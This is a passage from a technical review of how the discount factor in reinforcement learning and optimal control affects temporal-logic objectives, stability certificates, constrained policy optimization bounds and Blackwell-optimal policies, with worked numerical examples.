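A successful run makes infinitely many visits and scores exactly 1, no matter how slow it is. In the dock example, the two routes score 0.90 and 0.99 at every γ, so the agent chooses the correct route without being given any threshold.

The remaining error comes from runs that make accepting visits and then fail. It always makes the score too high. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the best score falls short of the highest possible satisfaction probability by at most

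2 × ln(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failing runs. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.02 for O = 1, but for O = 50 it exceeds 1 and says nothing.

Eventual discounting removes the bias against slow success but does not address late failure. For "always not A", every safe step is an accepting visit, so eventual discounting becomes ordinary discounting. The earlier machine that fails with probability 0.0001 per step still scores about 0.99 at γ = 0.99, because it makes about 10,000 accepting visits before it fails. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 when O is 10,000 would require γ of about 0.9999975.

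In some problems with infinitely many policies, O is infinite because there are policies that perform the task arbitrarily many times before failing. Voloshin and colleagues point out that a computer's finite precision leaves only finitely many policies, which makes O finite. But O could still be far too large for the bound to be useful, and the agent does not know O's value.

Voloshin and colleagues ran experiments in grid worlds, a continuous plane and a simple driving simulator. To speed up learning, they reused each recorded step as if the automaton had been in each of its other states. The benefit was clear in every environment except the driving simulator. The final policies appeared to do what the formulas required. But the researchers could not measure the satisfaction probability in the continuous tasks, which they call an open problem, so these tests do not show how close the policies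 came to the best possible.

### The trap of several solutions

Eventual discounting uses a factor of exactly 1 on most steps, which brings back the problem of the robot that stands still. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with three states. From the first, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent cannot leave either one. With γ = 1, the Bellman equation for the accepting state is V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, whose only solution is 1. For the non-accepting state it is V = V, which any number solves. If an algorithm converges to 2 for the non-accepting state, the agent will choose the action that leads there, which is certain to fail.

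Xuan and colleagues list several earlier works that allow a discount factor of 1, including one by Voloshin and colleagues. Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the solution is unique and correct if the designer sets the value to zero in every rejecting component. A rejecting component is a group of states that the system keeps moving among forever without visiting an accepting state.

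A learner can identify some of these states from the formula in advance, such as the automaton's trap. Others depend on the robot's surroundings, such as a room with no exit and no B inside, and a learner that does not know the transitions cannot list them. If the learner stores its values in a table that starts at zero, the values for such a room stay at zero because the robot never receives a reward there. A neural network's estimates for the room can rise, because updates for other states can also change them.

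### Averages instead of discounts

The long-run average reward is unaffected by any finite delay. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) examines whether it can replace discounting for LTL and for ω-regular properties, a somewhat larger class. It proves that if the reward cannot depend on the past, in general no translation of a property into a reward guarantees that the policy with the best average also has the highest probability of satisfying the property.

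In the example of Voloshin and colleagues, if each accepting state gives a reward of 1, the safe action averages 0.5 and the risky one 0.9, so maximizing average reward favors the risky action. The designer can fix this with one step of memory, by giving a reward of 1 whenever either of the last two steps was accepting, which raises the safe action's average to 1 and leaves the risky one's at 0.9. The paper's main theorem is that a reward machine with finite memory is enough for a correct translation in general.

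The paper also gives an algorithm for average rewards and proves that it converges, so an agent can learn these objectives in the limit without a γ. PAC guarantees are still impossible, so nobody can say in advance how long the agent must train.

### Value functions as certificates

None of these methods shows that a particular trained policy satisfies its formula. In a finite problem with known transition probabilities, a model checker can calculate the probability of satisfaction after training. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) propose an approach that could also work in continuous state spaces. They show that, with the right reward, if a policy satisfies its formula, its discounted value function contains a proof that it does.

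They write each formula as one or more pairs of sets, A and B, with the rule that a run which visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. For "always eventually B", A contains every state. For a safety formula, A is the trap and B is empty. The certificate is a function W that is never negative and meets these conditions on a set of states that the policy never leaves:

- In A but outside B, the expected value of W at the next step is lower by at least a fixed amount ε.
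- Outside both sets, the expected value of W at the next step is no higher than its current value.
- In B, W may rise by any amount.

W never rises on average outside B, so it is called a supermartingale. Since W cannot fall below zero, the probability that a run keeps passing through A without returning to B is zero.

The first theorem uses a reward of 1 in B and in every state from which the policy will never visit A or B again. If the policy satisfies the pair's rule with probability one, and the expected time from A to the next rewarded state is at most H steps, then W = 1/(1−γ) − V is a valid certificate for any γ between 0 and 1. The agent receives no reward until it reaches the next rewarded state, and each step towards that state removes one factor of γ from the discounted reward, so on average V rises and W falls.

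Discounting can shrink this fall but cannot reverse it, as with the value functions whose sign is exact. The theorem guarantees a fall of at least (1−γ)γ^(H−1) per step in A, or γ^(H−1) if the rewards continue without interruption once they begin. For H = 500 and γ = 0.99, these bounds are about 0.000066 and 0.0066, while W can be as large as 100. Any positive fall is enough when the values are exact, but a neural network's error could easily mask a fall this small.

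The reward in the first theorem can also be hard to specify. For "always eventually B", the designer only has to mark B. The same holds for policies trained with the accepting-state automata described above. For other pairs, the designer must know from which states the policy will never reach A or B, a requirement that Abate and colleagues consider generally unrealistic.

Their second theorem needs only the formula and a bound H on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B. It pays a reward in B, charges a penalty in A outside B, and discounts only at those states. The reward must be at least

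(γ^(−(H+1)) − 1) / (1−γ)

times the penalty. This is the same expression as the smallest sufficient penalty for failure in the previous section, with H + 1 in place of T. For H = 7 and γ = 0.99, the ratio is about 8.4, but for H = 500 it is about 15,300.

The second design leaves some steps undiscounted. Abate and colleagues say its Bellman update still eventually becomes a contraction under their assumptions. This does not hold in their own example, where the system settles into a safe region with no reward and no discounting. The equation there is again V = V, so a learning algorithm would need to fix the value at zero, as Xuan and colleagues recommend. A wrong value could prevent the designer from finding a valid certificate, but it could not make an unsafe policy pass, because any W that meets the conditions proves the result, however it was obtained.

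Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid with slippery moves, using eight formulas that ranged from simple reachability to repeated visits combined with safety. For each formula, they tested a policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and another that did not. All the successful policies produced valid certificates, and all the others failed the check. The standard model checker PRISM independently calculated satisfaction probabilities of 1 for the first group and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the second.

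These tests confirm the theorems but don't yet show that the method is useful for learning, because the values came from solving linear equations with known transition probabilities. The certificates also apply only to policies that succeed with probability one. A policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time can't get one, though a reach-avoid certificate could still give a lower bound on its probability of success. For large or continuous problems, the designer would have to find a set of states that the policy never leaves and check that a learned W meets the conditions throughout that set. Abate and colleagues leave open how to diagnose and correct the network's errors when that check fails.

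## Stability of controllers that minimise a discounted cost

Control engineers prove stability with Lyapunov functions, a deterministic counterpart of supermartingale certificates. A controller makes a target state stable if trajectories that start near the target stay near it and eventually converge to it. A drone that must hover at a fixed point needs this property, because an unstable controller can carry it out of any safe region around that point.

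A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step along every trajectory. If the function also grows with distance from the target, a trajectory on which it falls to zero must converge to the target.

### The step that fails

The optimal cost of a control problem is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. Suppose the cost g of a step is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the controller minimises the undiscounted total. The optimal cost V(x) from state x then satisfies the Bellman equation V(x) = g + V(x′), where x′ is the next state. V therefore falls by g at each step, so it is a Lyapunov function.

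With discounting, the equation is V(x) = g + γV(x′). Now it is γV(x′) that must be smaller than V(x), while V(x′) itself can be larger:

V(x′) = (V(x) − g) / γ.

The discounted cost V falls from one step to the next only if the current cost g is greater than (1−γ)V(x). This threshold is a weighted average of the current and all future costs, where the cost t steps ahead has weight (1−γ)γ^t. If costs rise along the trajectory, the current cost can be below this average, and V then rises.

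A controller can have a finite discounted cost even if the state grows without bound. If the cost is quadratic in the state, the discounted total is finite whenever the state grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step. At γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.5 per cent per step, or 150-fold over 1,000 steps. For linear systems, *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by showing that V is a Lyapunov function for the system in which every next state is multiplied by √γ. This scaled system can be stable when the real one is not.

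### A one-dimensional example

Take the system x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u². Without control, the state doubles at every step. The optimal cost has the form V(x) = px², and the Bellman equation is

px² = min over u of { x² + u² + γp(2x + u)² }.

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2γp/(1+γp) × x, so the next state is

x′ = 2x / (1+γp).

Putting this control back into the Bellman equation gives the discounted Riccati equation for p,

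p = 1 + 4γp / (1+γp).

The controller stabilises the system if γp exceeds 1. When γp = 1, the Riccati equation gives p = 3, so γ = 1/3. Since γp rises with γ, the optimal controller stabilises the system only when γ is above 1/3.

| Discount factor | Optimal cost from x = 1 | Factor by which the state changes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 4.16 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 |
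| 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.73 |

At γ = 0.2, a state that starts at 1 grows to about 650 after 20 steps. The total discounted cost is still only 2.24, because each step's cost is 1.91 times the previous step's but has one fifth of the weight. This optimal cost is lower than that of the stable system at γ = 0.9, so comparing optimal costs alone would favour the unstable system.

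Few engineers would use a discount factor as low as 1/3, but the threshold can be much higher. For x′ = ax + u with a > 1 and cost x² + ru², the same calculation gives

γ > r(a−1) / (1 + ar(a−1)).

As the control cost increases, this threshold rises towards 1/a. A system that drifts away slowly therefore needs a γ close to one. With a = 1.001 and r = 1,000,000, the threshold is 0.998. At γ = 0.99 the optimal controller barely acts, and the state still grows by 0.09 per cent per step, or more than 6,000-fold over 10,000 steps. As with slow failures, the harm takes longer to develop than the effective horizon.

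### How large γ must be

For nonlinear systems there is usually no such formula. Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher (2015), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, give a sufficient condition in continuous time, where the weight of a cost is e^(−rate × time). They assume that g ≥ K × V for every state and control, with a constant K above the discount rate. Along an optimal trajectory,

dV/dt = rate × V − g ≤ −(K − rate) × V,

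so V shrinks exponentially. If V also lies between two increasing functions of the distance to the target, the target is stable.

The designer can check the assumption without knowing V. Suppose some control, not necessarily the optimal one, keeps the distance to the target below M × e^(−δt) times its initial value. If the cost is the squared distance, the assumption holds for every discount rate below 2δ/(M²−1). With δ = 1 per second and M = 2, the rate must be below 0.67 per second. If the state may first move ten times as far away before it returns, M is 10 and the limit is 0.02 per second, an effective horizon of about 50 seconds. A controller with a shorter horizon may not make the initial detour.

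Gaitsgory and colleagues tested the approach on a predator-prey model in which the controller removes predators to bring both populations from 1.4 to a steady state at 1 and 1.26. The trajectories converged at all four discount rates tested, from 0.1 to 1. They note that their theory gives no easily computable limit for this example. The test is also lenient because the uncontrolled populations circle an equilibrium instead of moving away from it, so even weak control can make them converge.

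The discrete-time version comes from Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*. It requires V(x) to be at most C times the lowest possible cost of a step from x, with

C < 1/(1−γ).

In the one-dimensional example, the lowest cost of a step is x², so the condition is p < 1/(1−γ), which holds for γ above 0.75. A designer who cannot solve the Riccati equation can bound C using the control u = −2x, which reaches the target in one step at a cost of 5x². C is then at most 5, so any γ above 0.8 guarantees stability. Both bounds on γ are valid, but they are far above the true threshold of 1/3.

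Much of the gap comes from comparing V with the lowest possible step cost instead of the step cost under the optimal control. Using the latter gives a condition that is almost exactly equivalent to V being a Lyapunov function. The table shows the range of γ that each condition certifies for three linear systems with quadratic costs.

| System | Comparison with the cheapest control | Comparison with the optimal control | Controller actually stable |
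|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = 2x + u | above 0.75 | above 0.33 | above 0.33 |
| Two-variable example of Gaitsgory and colleagues | above 0.846 | above 0.334 | above 0.311 |
| Two-variable example of de Brusse and colleagues | at best above 0.97 | above 0.97 | above 0.12 or below 0.02 |

In the second system, the state converges for discount factors between 0.311 and 0.334, but V rises on some steps, so a rising V does not prove instability. In the third system, V fails as a Lyapunov function over most of the range in which the controller is stable.

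The third system also shows that raising γ can make a controlled system unstable. This system is stable without control, and it stays stable when γ is below 0.02 because the controller hardly acts. When γ is between 0.02 and 0.12, the controller acts but gives too little weight to future costs, which makes the system unstable. Above 0.12, it gives them enough weight to make the system stable again.

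De Brusse and colleagues prove a weaker sufficient condition, which certifies that their example is stable for γ of 0.30 and above. For a system with one state variable, the condition gives the exact threshold. They also show that the controller is stable if and only if adding some quadratic function to γV produces a Lyapunov function. When the dynamics are known, an engineer can check stability by calculating the eigenvalues of the controlled system. Conditions on V are useful mainly when an algorithm has learned V and the engineer wants to use it to certify stability.

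### Costs that can be zero away from the target

The conditions so far require a cost that is positive everywhere except at the target. A cost that depends only on a cart's position violates this, because it is zero even when the cart passes the target position at high speed. Postoyan, Buşoniu, Nešić and Daafouz covered such cases in *Stability analysis of discrete-time infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost* (2017). Gaitsgory and colleagues credit this paper and its 2014 conference version with the first stability conditions for discounted nonlinear problems in discrete time.

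As Gaitsgory and colleagues summarise it, the paper assumes that the cost is never negative and that V is below some function of the distance to the target, the same one for every γ. It also assumes detectability, which means that the state cannot stay away from the target for long without incurring a cost. Formally, there is a nonnegative function W with

W(x′) − W(x) ≤ −α(distance) + χ(g),

where α and χ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. When the current cost is low, W must fall, which makes up for V not falling.

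The conclusion is semiglobal practical stability. For any large starting region and any small region around the target, there is a threshold for γ above which every trajectory from the large region ends up in the small one. A simple case shows why the result stops short of full convergence. If χ(g) = g, then V + W changes in one step by at most

(1−γ)/γ × V(x) − α(distance).

Raising γ shrinks the first term, but α may be much smaller than V both very close to the target and very far from it. In that case, a given γ makes V + W fall only at distances in between. If V is at most a fixed multiple of α at every distance, a large enough γ gives full convergence.

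Gaitsgory and colleagues replace detectability with strict dissipativity, which lets them reshape the cost to be positive away from an equilibrium without changing the optimal trajectories. Their approach covers a chemical reactor whose controller maximises the output of one substance, so its cost is negative. Each step lasts 0.0033 hours (about 12 seconds). At γ = 0.999, the reactor settled within about 0.001 of the best steady state, in rescaled units, but at 0.9 and 0.8 it visibly missed that state. A plant like this can look steady while running at the wrong temperature, which matters if its safety limits assume the right one.

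### Approximately optimal and learned controllers

A numerical method or a neural network finds only an approximately optimal controller. Gaitsgory and colleagues (2015) prove that the state still converges if the controller recomputes its plan at regular intervals and the plan's excess cost is at most a small fixed fraction of V at that moment. The permitted error therefore shrinks as the state approaches the target. If the method cannot reduce its error below some minimum, V falls only to a level proportional to that minimum and the state stays in a region around the target, even when the discount rate is low enough for exact convergence under the optimal control.

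When the optimal controller is unstable because γ has to stay low, a designer can look for a stable controller with only a slightly higher discounted cost. In the one-dimensional example at γ = 0.2, the optimal control is u = −0.62x, but the coefficient must be between −3 and −1 for stability. The control u = −1.1x shrinks the state by 10 per cent per step and raises the discounted cost by 18 per cent.

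De Brusse and colleagues automate this search for linear systems with convex optimisation. One method searches for the stable controller closest to the optimal one, and in their example the result had a discounted cost within 0.1 per cent of the optimum at every γ. A second method, which limits the cost from a chosen starting state, gave a cost up to 30 per cent higher. They also modify policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a controller and improving it. Their version takes a step towards each improved controller that is small enough to keep the system stable, and the cost never rises from one iteration to the next. The algorithm needs the system matrices and a stable controller to start from, so it does not solve the problem for an agent that has to learn unknown dynamics.

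Random disturbances weaken the guarantee further because they can keep pushing the state away from the target. In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove recurrence instead, which means the state reaches a region around the target with probability one and keeps returning to it. The discount factor again determines how small that region can be. The state can still leave the region, so recurrence alone does not rule out entering a failure set.

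### Reaching a target and staying there

All these results derive stability from a single discounted cost. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2026) instead uses two functions. The task is to reach a target without failing, then remain safe and settle inside the target forever, even under the worst disturbance.

A robust control Lyapunov-value function can be used to establish stability. It measures the state's distance from a small set in which the controller can hold the system, multiplies the distance at time t by e^(θt), and takes the largest result along the trajectory. Unlike discounting, this gives late deviations more weight than early ones. The value is finite only if the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−θt), so a finite value guarantees exponential convergence to the set.

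The method then combines this function with a discounted reach-avoid value:

- Compute the Lyapunov-type function and find its largest level set that fits inside the target. Once the system enters this region, a controller can keep it there.
- Use that region as the new target in a reach-avoid problem with discounted margins. The Lyapunov-type function, cut off at a fixed level to keep it bounded, supplies the target margin.
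- Follow the reach-avoid controller until the system enters the region, then switch to the Lyapunov controller.

Li and colleagues prove that, at any positive discount rate, the sign of this value indicates success at exactly the states from which the task is possible, as with the sign-preserving values described earlier. The system stays safe after the switch only if the region contains no unsafe states, as in their example.

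The paper uses γ for the discount rate, so a larger γ means heavier discounting, the opposite of a larger discount factor. Its advice to choose a "moderately large" γ for faster computation therefore means discounting more. Li and colleagues illustrate the limits with a point that moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. The point must get within 1 of the origin without going beyond 2, and the computation uses time steps of 0.02 seconds.

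| Discount rate per second | Equivalent discount factor per step | Steps until the computation stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 85 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 6 |

The longest trip takes about 50 steps. The controller uses the computation's intermediate results, one for each remaining step, because following the slope of the final value does not guarantee arrival. At rates of 10 and 100, the computation stops too early to supply these results, because the values are so small that their changes pass the solver's convergence test. At a rate of 100, the exact value near the edge of the safe region has a magnitude below 10⁻⁴⁵, and its computed sign is wrong. In this case, the error rejects states from which the point could succeed.

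Their larger test is a simulated car that moves at constant speed past three obstacles to a disc of radius 1. The car cannot stop, so it has no resting point and must circle inside the disc. Raising the rate from 1.5 to 10,000 cut the average computation time for the reach-avoid value from 76 seconds to 1.9. The computed set of successful starting states was the same at rates of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, but its boundary became inaccurate at 5 and above. At rates of 1.5 and 3, the car reached the disc and stayed there, whereas a car with only the reach-avoid controller repeatedly left and came back. At 5 and 10, the trajectories ended before reaching the disc because the controller ran out of intermediate results.

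Li and colleagues suggest a rate between one and three times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, or between 1 and 3 for this car. They computed both functions on a grid, so this form of the method is limited to systems with few state variables.

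## What is lost by moving the discount factor closer to one

Raising γ toward one shrinks most of the errors described so far, but it also magnifies mistakes in the learned value function, and the algorithm needs more updates and more data to learn it. Beyond some point, a higher γ weakens a guarantee.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a neural network has learned the value of a fixed policy. If its estimates were exact, the two sides of the Bellman equation would agree at every state. The amount by which they differ is the Bellman error. Suppose this error is at most ε at every state, and let e be the largest difference between the learned value and the true one. The learned value at a state can be wrong by ε because of the Bellman error there, and by a further γe because it relies on the learned value at the next state. So

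e ≤ ε + γe, which gives e ≤ ε/(1−γ).

A Bellman error of 0.0001 can therefore hide a value error of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and of 0.1 at γ = 0.999.

Moving the discount factor γ closer to one makes a uniform error in the learned values harder to detect from the Bellman equation. Suppose a process never ends and the learned value is 0.1 too high at every state. The left-hand side of the equation is then too high by 0.1 and the right-hand side by 0.1γ, so at γ = 0.999 the two sides differ by only 0.0001. At γ = 1 the two sides agree, so checking the equation cannot detect the error.

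The damage is often smaller. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) derives an exact formula, in an appendix, for the error at the start of a run. The error equals the average Bellman error over the states that the policy visits, with later visits discounted, divided by 1−γ. Bellman errors of opposite sign therefore cancel, and errors at states that the policy never visits have no effect.

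Short runs also limit the total error, as in the finite-horizon recursion described earlier. If every run ends within N steps and the end-state values are exact, the total error is at most Nε for any γ, including 1.

### The best γ for a provable bound

Attenuation favours a high γ and error amplification favours a low one. Suppose a policy reaches its goal safely with probability 0.95, every success takes 100 steps, and the Bellman error is at most 0.0001. To keep the lower bound sound, the designer has to subtract ε/(1−γ) from the learned value. If the learned value happens to be exactly right, this leaves

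0.95γ^100 − 0.0001/(1−γ).

| Discount factor | Discounted value | Allowance for error | Provable bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.9995 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.9999 | 0.94 | 1.00 | none |

The best γ is about 0.9989, where the bound is 0.76. At γ = 0.9999, the discounted value is very close to the true probability, but the allowance for error is so large that the bound is vacuous.

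When the effective horizon is much longer than the task, γ^T is close to 1 − T(1−γ). The best γ for a success probability p is then about 1 − √(ε/(pT)), and the bound falls short of p by about 2√(εpT). This shortfall grows with the square root of both the task's length and the Bellman error ε. With the same Bellman error, a 500-step task gets a bound of at most 0.54. Certifying 0.9 for the 100-step task requires a Bellman error 15 times smaller, about 0.0000066.

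This trade-off exists because the designer does not know how long a run can last. If every run, successful or not, ends within 100 steps, the value error is at most 0.01 and the bound at γ = 1 is 0.94. Proving such a time limit would improve the guarantee for this policy more than any choice of γ.

### More updates and more data

A Bellman update may remove only a fraction 1−γ of the error, so reducing an error to 1 per cent of its original size can take 459 updates at γ = 0.99, about 4,600 at 0.999 and about 46,000 at 0.9999. Designers can reduce the number of updates with methods such as annealing γ or using the longer windows of λ-Reachability.

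The need for data can grow even faster. Because of the factor 1/(1−γ)³ in Lu and Yi's bound, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy in the return by 1,000. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, gives the counterpart for tasks with a fixed horizon of H steps and no discounting. With S states and A actions, learning a policy within ε of the best takes about

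S × A × H³ / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. When the learner describes states by d features and the problem is linear in them, the survey gives a sufficient number proportional to d³H⁴/ε².

These rates allow for a reward at every step, so the largest possible return also grows with H. If a designer accepts an error proportional to H, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H rather than H³. A reach-avoid task gives a total reward of at most 1, so the cubic rate probably overstates how many episodes it needs.

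Jiang and colleagues studied a learner that deliberately uses a lower γ than the one that matters, γ*, to save data. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, adapts their bound on the resulting loss. With rewards of at most 1 per step, it has two parts:

- 1/(1−γ*) − 1/(1−γ), the loss from looking less far ahead
- an estimation error proportional to 1/((1−γ)²√n), where n is the number of samples per state and action.

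The part of the bound that covers the loss from looking less far ahead equals the difference between the two effective horizons. For γ* = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, it is 900, out of a largest possible loss of 1,000. Denis objects that such bounds often exceed the largest possible loss, and that no amount of data reduces this part of the bound.

In the safety tasks of Pan and colleagues, too, the competing methods did worse at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99.

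### A safety bound with the horizon squared

Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam et al.) improves a policy in small steps while trying to keep its expected discounted cost below a limit d. Before each step, it must predict the new policy's cost from runs of the old one. The prediction uses the cost advantage, which is the extra discounted cost of choosing an action once and then returning to the old policy.

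If the algorithm knew which states the new policy would visit, it could average the advantage over them and divide by 1−γ to get the exact change in cost. It only has the states that the old policy visited. A small change in how the policy acts can gradually lead to quite different states, and Achiam and colleagues prove that the distribution of visited states can shift by up to γ/(1−γ) times the average change in the actions. One factor of 1/(1−γ) therefore comes from adding up costs over time and another from this drift. The cost of the new policy is at most

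d + √(2D) × γA / (1−γ)².

D is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence allowed between the old and new policies in a single step. A is the new policy's average cost advantage at the state where that average is largest in magnitude.

The experiments used γ = 0.995, D = 0.01 and limits between 0.1 and 10. The table keeps D = 0.01 and assumes a cost of at most 1 per step.

| Discount factor | Possible excess over the limit | Largest possible discounted cost |
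|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 × A | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 × A | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5,629 × A | 200 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 × A | 1,000 |

With a limit of 10 and A = 0.01, the bound at γ = 0.995 is 66. When A exceeds 0.034, the bound is above 200, so it no longer rules anything out.

The measured costs were far lower. Simulated robots either earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower strip, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. Achiam and colleagues plot the costs but don't list the values. They report that the cost followed the limit almost exactly in the two simplest tasks and approximately in the others. For the legged robots, they added to the cost a predicted risk of entering an unsafe state within the next 20 steps. This offset most of the remaining error, though the policies nearly met the limit without it.

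A designer could tighten the bound by taking smaller steps. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 at γ = 0.995 with A = 1 would require a D of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 30 million times smaller than in the experiments. This overstates the problem, because A also shrinks when the policy changes less. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical, particularly for γ close to one. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a later algorithm, has the same difficulty with its own theoretical coefficients. It also limits the step size directly and then checks each update against the estimated constraints.

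The experiments also give direct evidence that looking too far ahead can be unsafe. To estimate advantages, the algorithm can multiply later terms by an extra factor λ and rely on a learned value function for the rest. With λ = 1 for the costs, it substantially overestimated the cost gradient for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose λ = 0.5, which shortens the effective horizon of these estimates to about two steps, even with γ still at 0.995.

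*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the 2017 update. *ACPO* (2023) replaces the discounted cost with the long-run average cost per step and derives a worst-case violation for that setting. The average has no discount factor, but a cost that occurs only once does not change it, so assigning a cost of 1 at the moment of failure would have no effect. If the designer instead assigns a cost of 1 to every step after a permanent failure, the long-run average cost equals the probability of ever failing.

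### When the ranking stops changing

A designer who needs only the best policy, not an accurate probability, can stop raising γ once it gives the correct ranking of policies. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to one is called Blackwell-optimal, and it also has the highest long-run average reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and proves that this value exists in every finite decision process.

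Suppose the delivery robot on the factory floor can also crawl. On each step while crawling, it reaches the dock with probability 0.00095 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.00005.

| Range of γ | Best choice | Probability of safe delivery |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.99415 | fast driving | 0.60 |
| 0.99415 to 0.99994 | careful driving | 0.90 |
| above 0.99994 | crawling | 0.95 |

The Blackwell discount factor is about 0.99994, which gives an effective horizon of about 16,000 steps. A designer who raises γ from 0.995 to 0.9999 and sees the robot drive carefully throughout might conclude that the policy has settled. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a designer can be misled in this way any number of times. For any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, they construct a problem with two policies in which the better policy changes at exactly those values.

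They also give a threshold that a designer can calculate in advance. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so two policies tie where a certain polynomial is zero. That polynomial is also zero at γ = 1. If all the probabilities and rewards are fractions with denominator m, it can be written with whole-number coefficients, and a theorem from 1979 gives a minimum distance between the distinct roots of any such polynomial. The last tie must therefore lie at least that far below 1. With S states and rewards of at most r/m in size, the distance is

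η = 1 / (2 × N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N), where N = 2S−1 and L = 2S × r × m^(2S) × 4^S.

A model of the factory floor needs only two states, driving and finished, if the robot receives the expected reward for each choice. With m = 100,000 and r = 6,000, the formula gives η ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷⁹. The true threshold is 0.00006 below one, so this η is smaller than necessary by more than 70 orders of magnitude. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 − η from 1, because the nearest number below 1 that it can represent is about 10⁻¹⁶ away.

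The result matters mainly for theory. The running time of linear programming depends on the number of digits in η instead of its size, so Grand-Clément and Petrik's algorithm can find a Blackwell-optimal policy for any finite problem in polynomial time. Most recent algorithms for average reward need extra assumptions, such as how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour. But the new algorithm needs every transition probability as an exact fraction, which a learning agent does not have. It could be possible to lower the threshold, since the theorem about roots covers all polynomials, not only those that arise from decision processes.

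### From a policy to its range of discount factors

An engineer may have a policy that another method has shown to be safe, and want to know whether further training would keep it. The engineer then needs to find the values of γ for which this policy is optimal. *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* gives a procedure for finding the γ at which two policies are equally good, and extends it to a complete map of the best policies over any range of γ.

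A policy is optimal if changing its action in any single state never raises the value. Checking each change comes down to finding the sign of a polynomial in γ, so the result can switch only at the polynomial's roots. Careful driving has to be checked against fast driving and against crawling, and the roots from these two checks are the ends of careful driving's range of γ in the table.

If the range is empty, no discount factor will make the algorithm keep the policy, and the designer has to change the reward. Learned policies are rarely exactly optimal, so in practice it is more useful to find the values of γ at which the policy is within a chosen tolerance of optimal. Both calculations require a model of the transition probabilities.

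### Long horizons with sparse rewards

Denis studies a simple problem in which the right γ is hard to choose. The agent can stay where it is and receive a small reward r on every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place where it receives a reward of 1 on every step. Staying is worth r/(1−γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1−γ), so the agent walks only if γ^H exceeds r. With H = 1,000, this requires γ above 0.9954 for r = 0.01 and above 0.9993 for r = 0.5.

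A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate the threshold. Denis proves that knowing only two of these three values is not enough, because for any γ the designer chooses, there is a problem consistent with the two known values in which the agent stays with the small reward forever.

Setting the discount factor just above the threshold does not solve the problem either. The two policies have equal values at the threshold and almost equal values slightly above it, so an algorithm that is guaranteed only to find a nearly optimal policy may return either one. Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, which has a PAC guarantee, on a problem whose threshold is about 0.8472.

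| | γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold | γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted error | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Difference in value between the policies | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Samples used | 26 billion | 100 billion |
| Runs that found the better policy | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At γ = 0.85 the difference was still 40 times smaller than the permitted error, so the PAC guarantee did not ensure those five successes. The paper, which Denis labels as work in progress, covers only this one small problem. The problem needed billions of samples even though its effective horizon is under seven steps.

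### Why low discount factors learn badly

High discount factors have drawbacks, but low ones often perform poorly with neural networks in practice, even when the optimal policy for the low discount factor is the right one. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) describes experiments designed to separate the possible reasons.

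The first experiments used small grid tasks that scored the agent on its undiscounted reward over 12 steps. The best policy for each γ was calculated, so learning played no part. The best score came from a high γ in one task, a low γ in another, and an intermediate γ in a third, where wind could blow the agent into a harmful object unless it took a longer detour.

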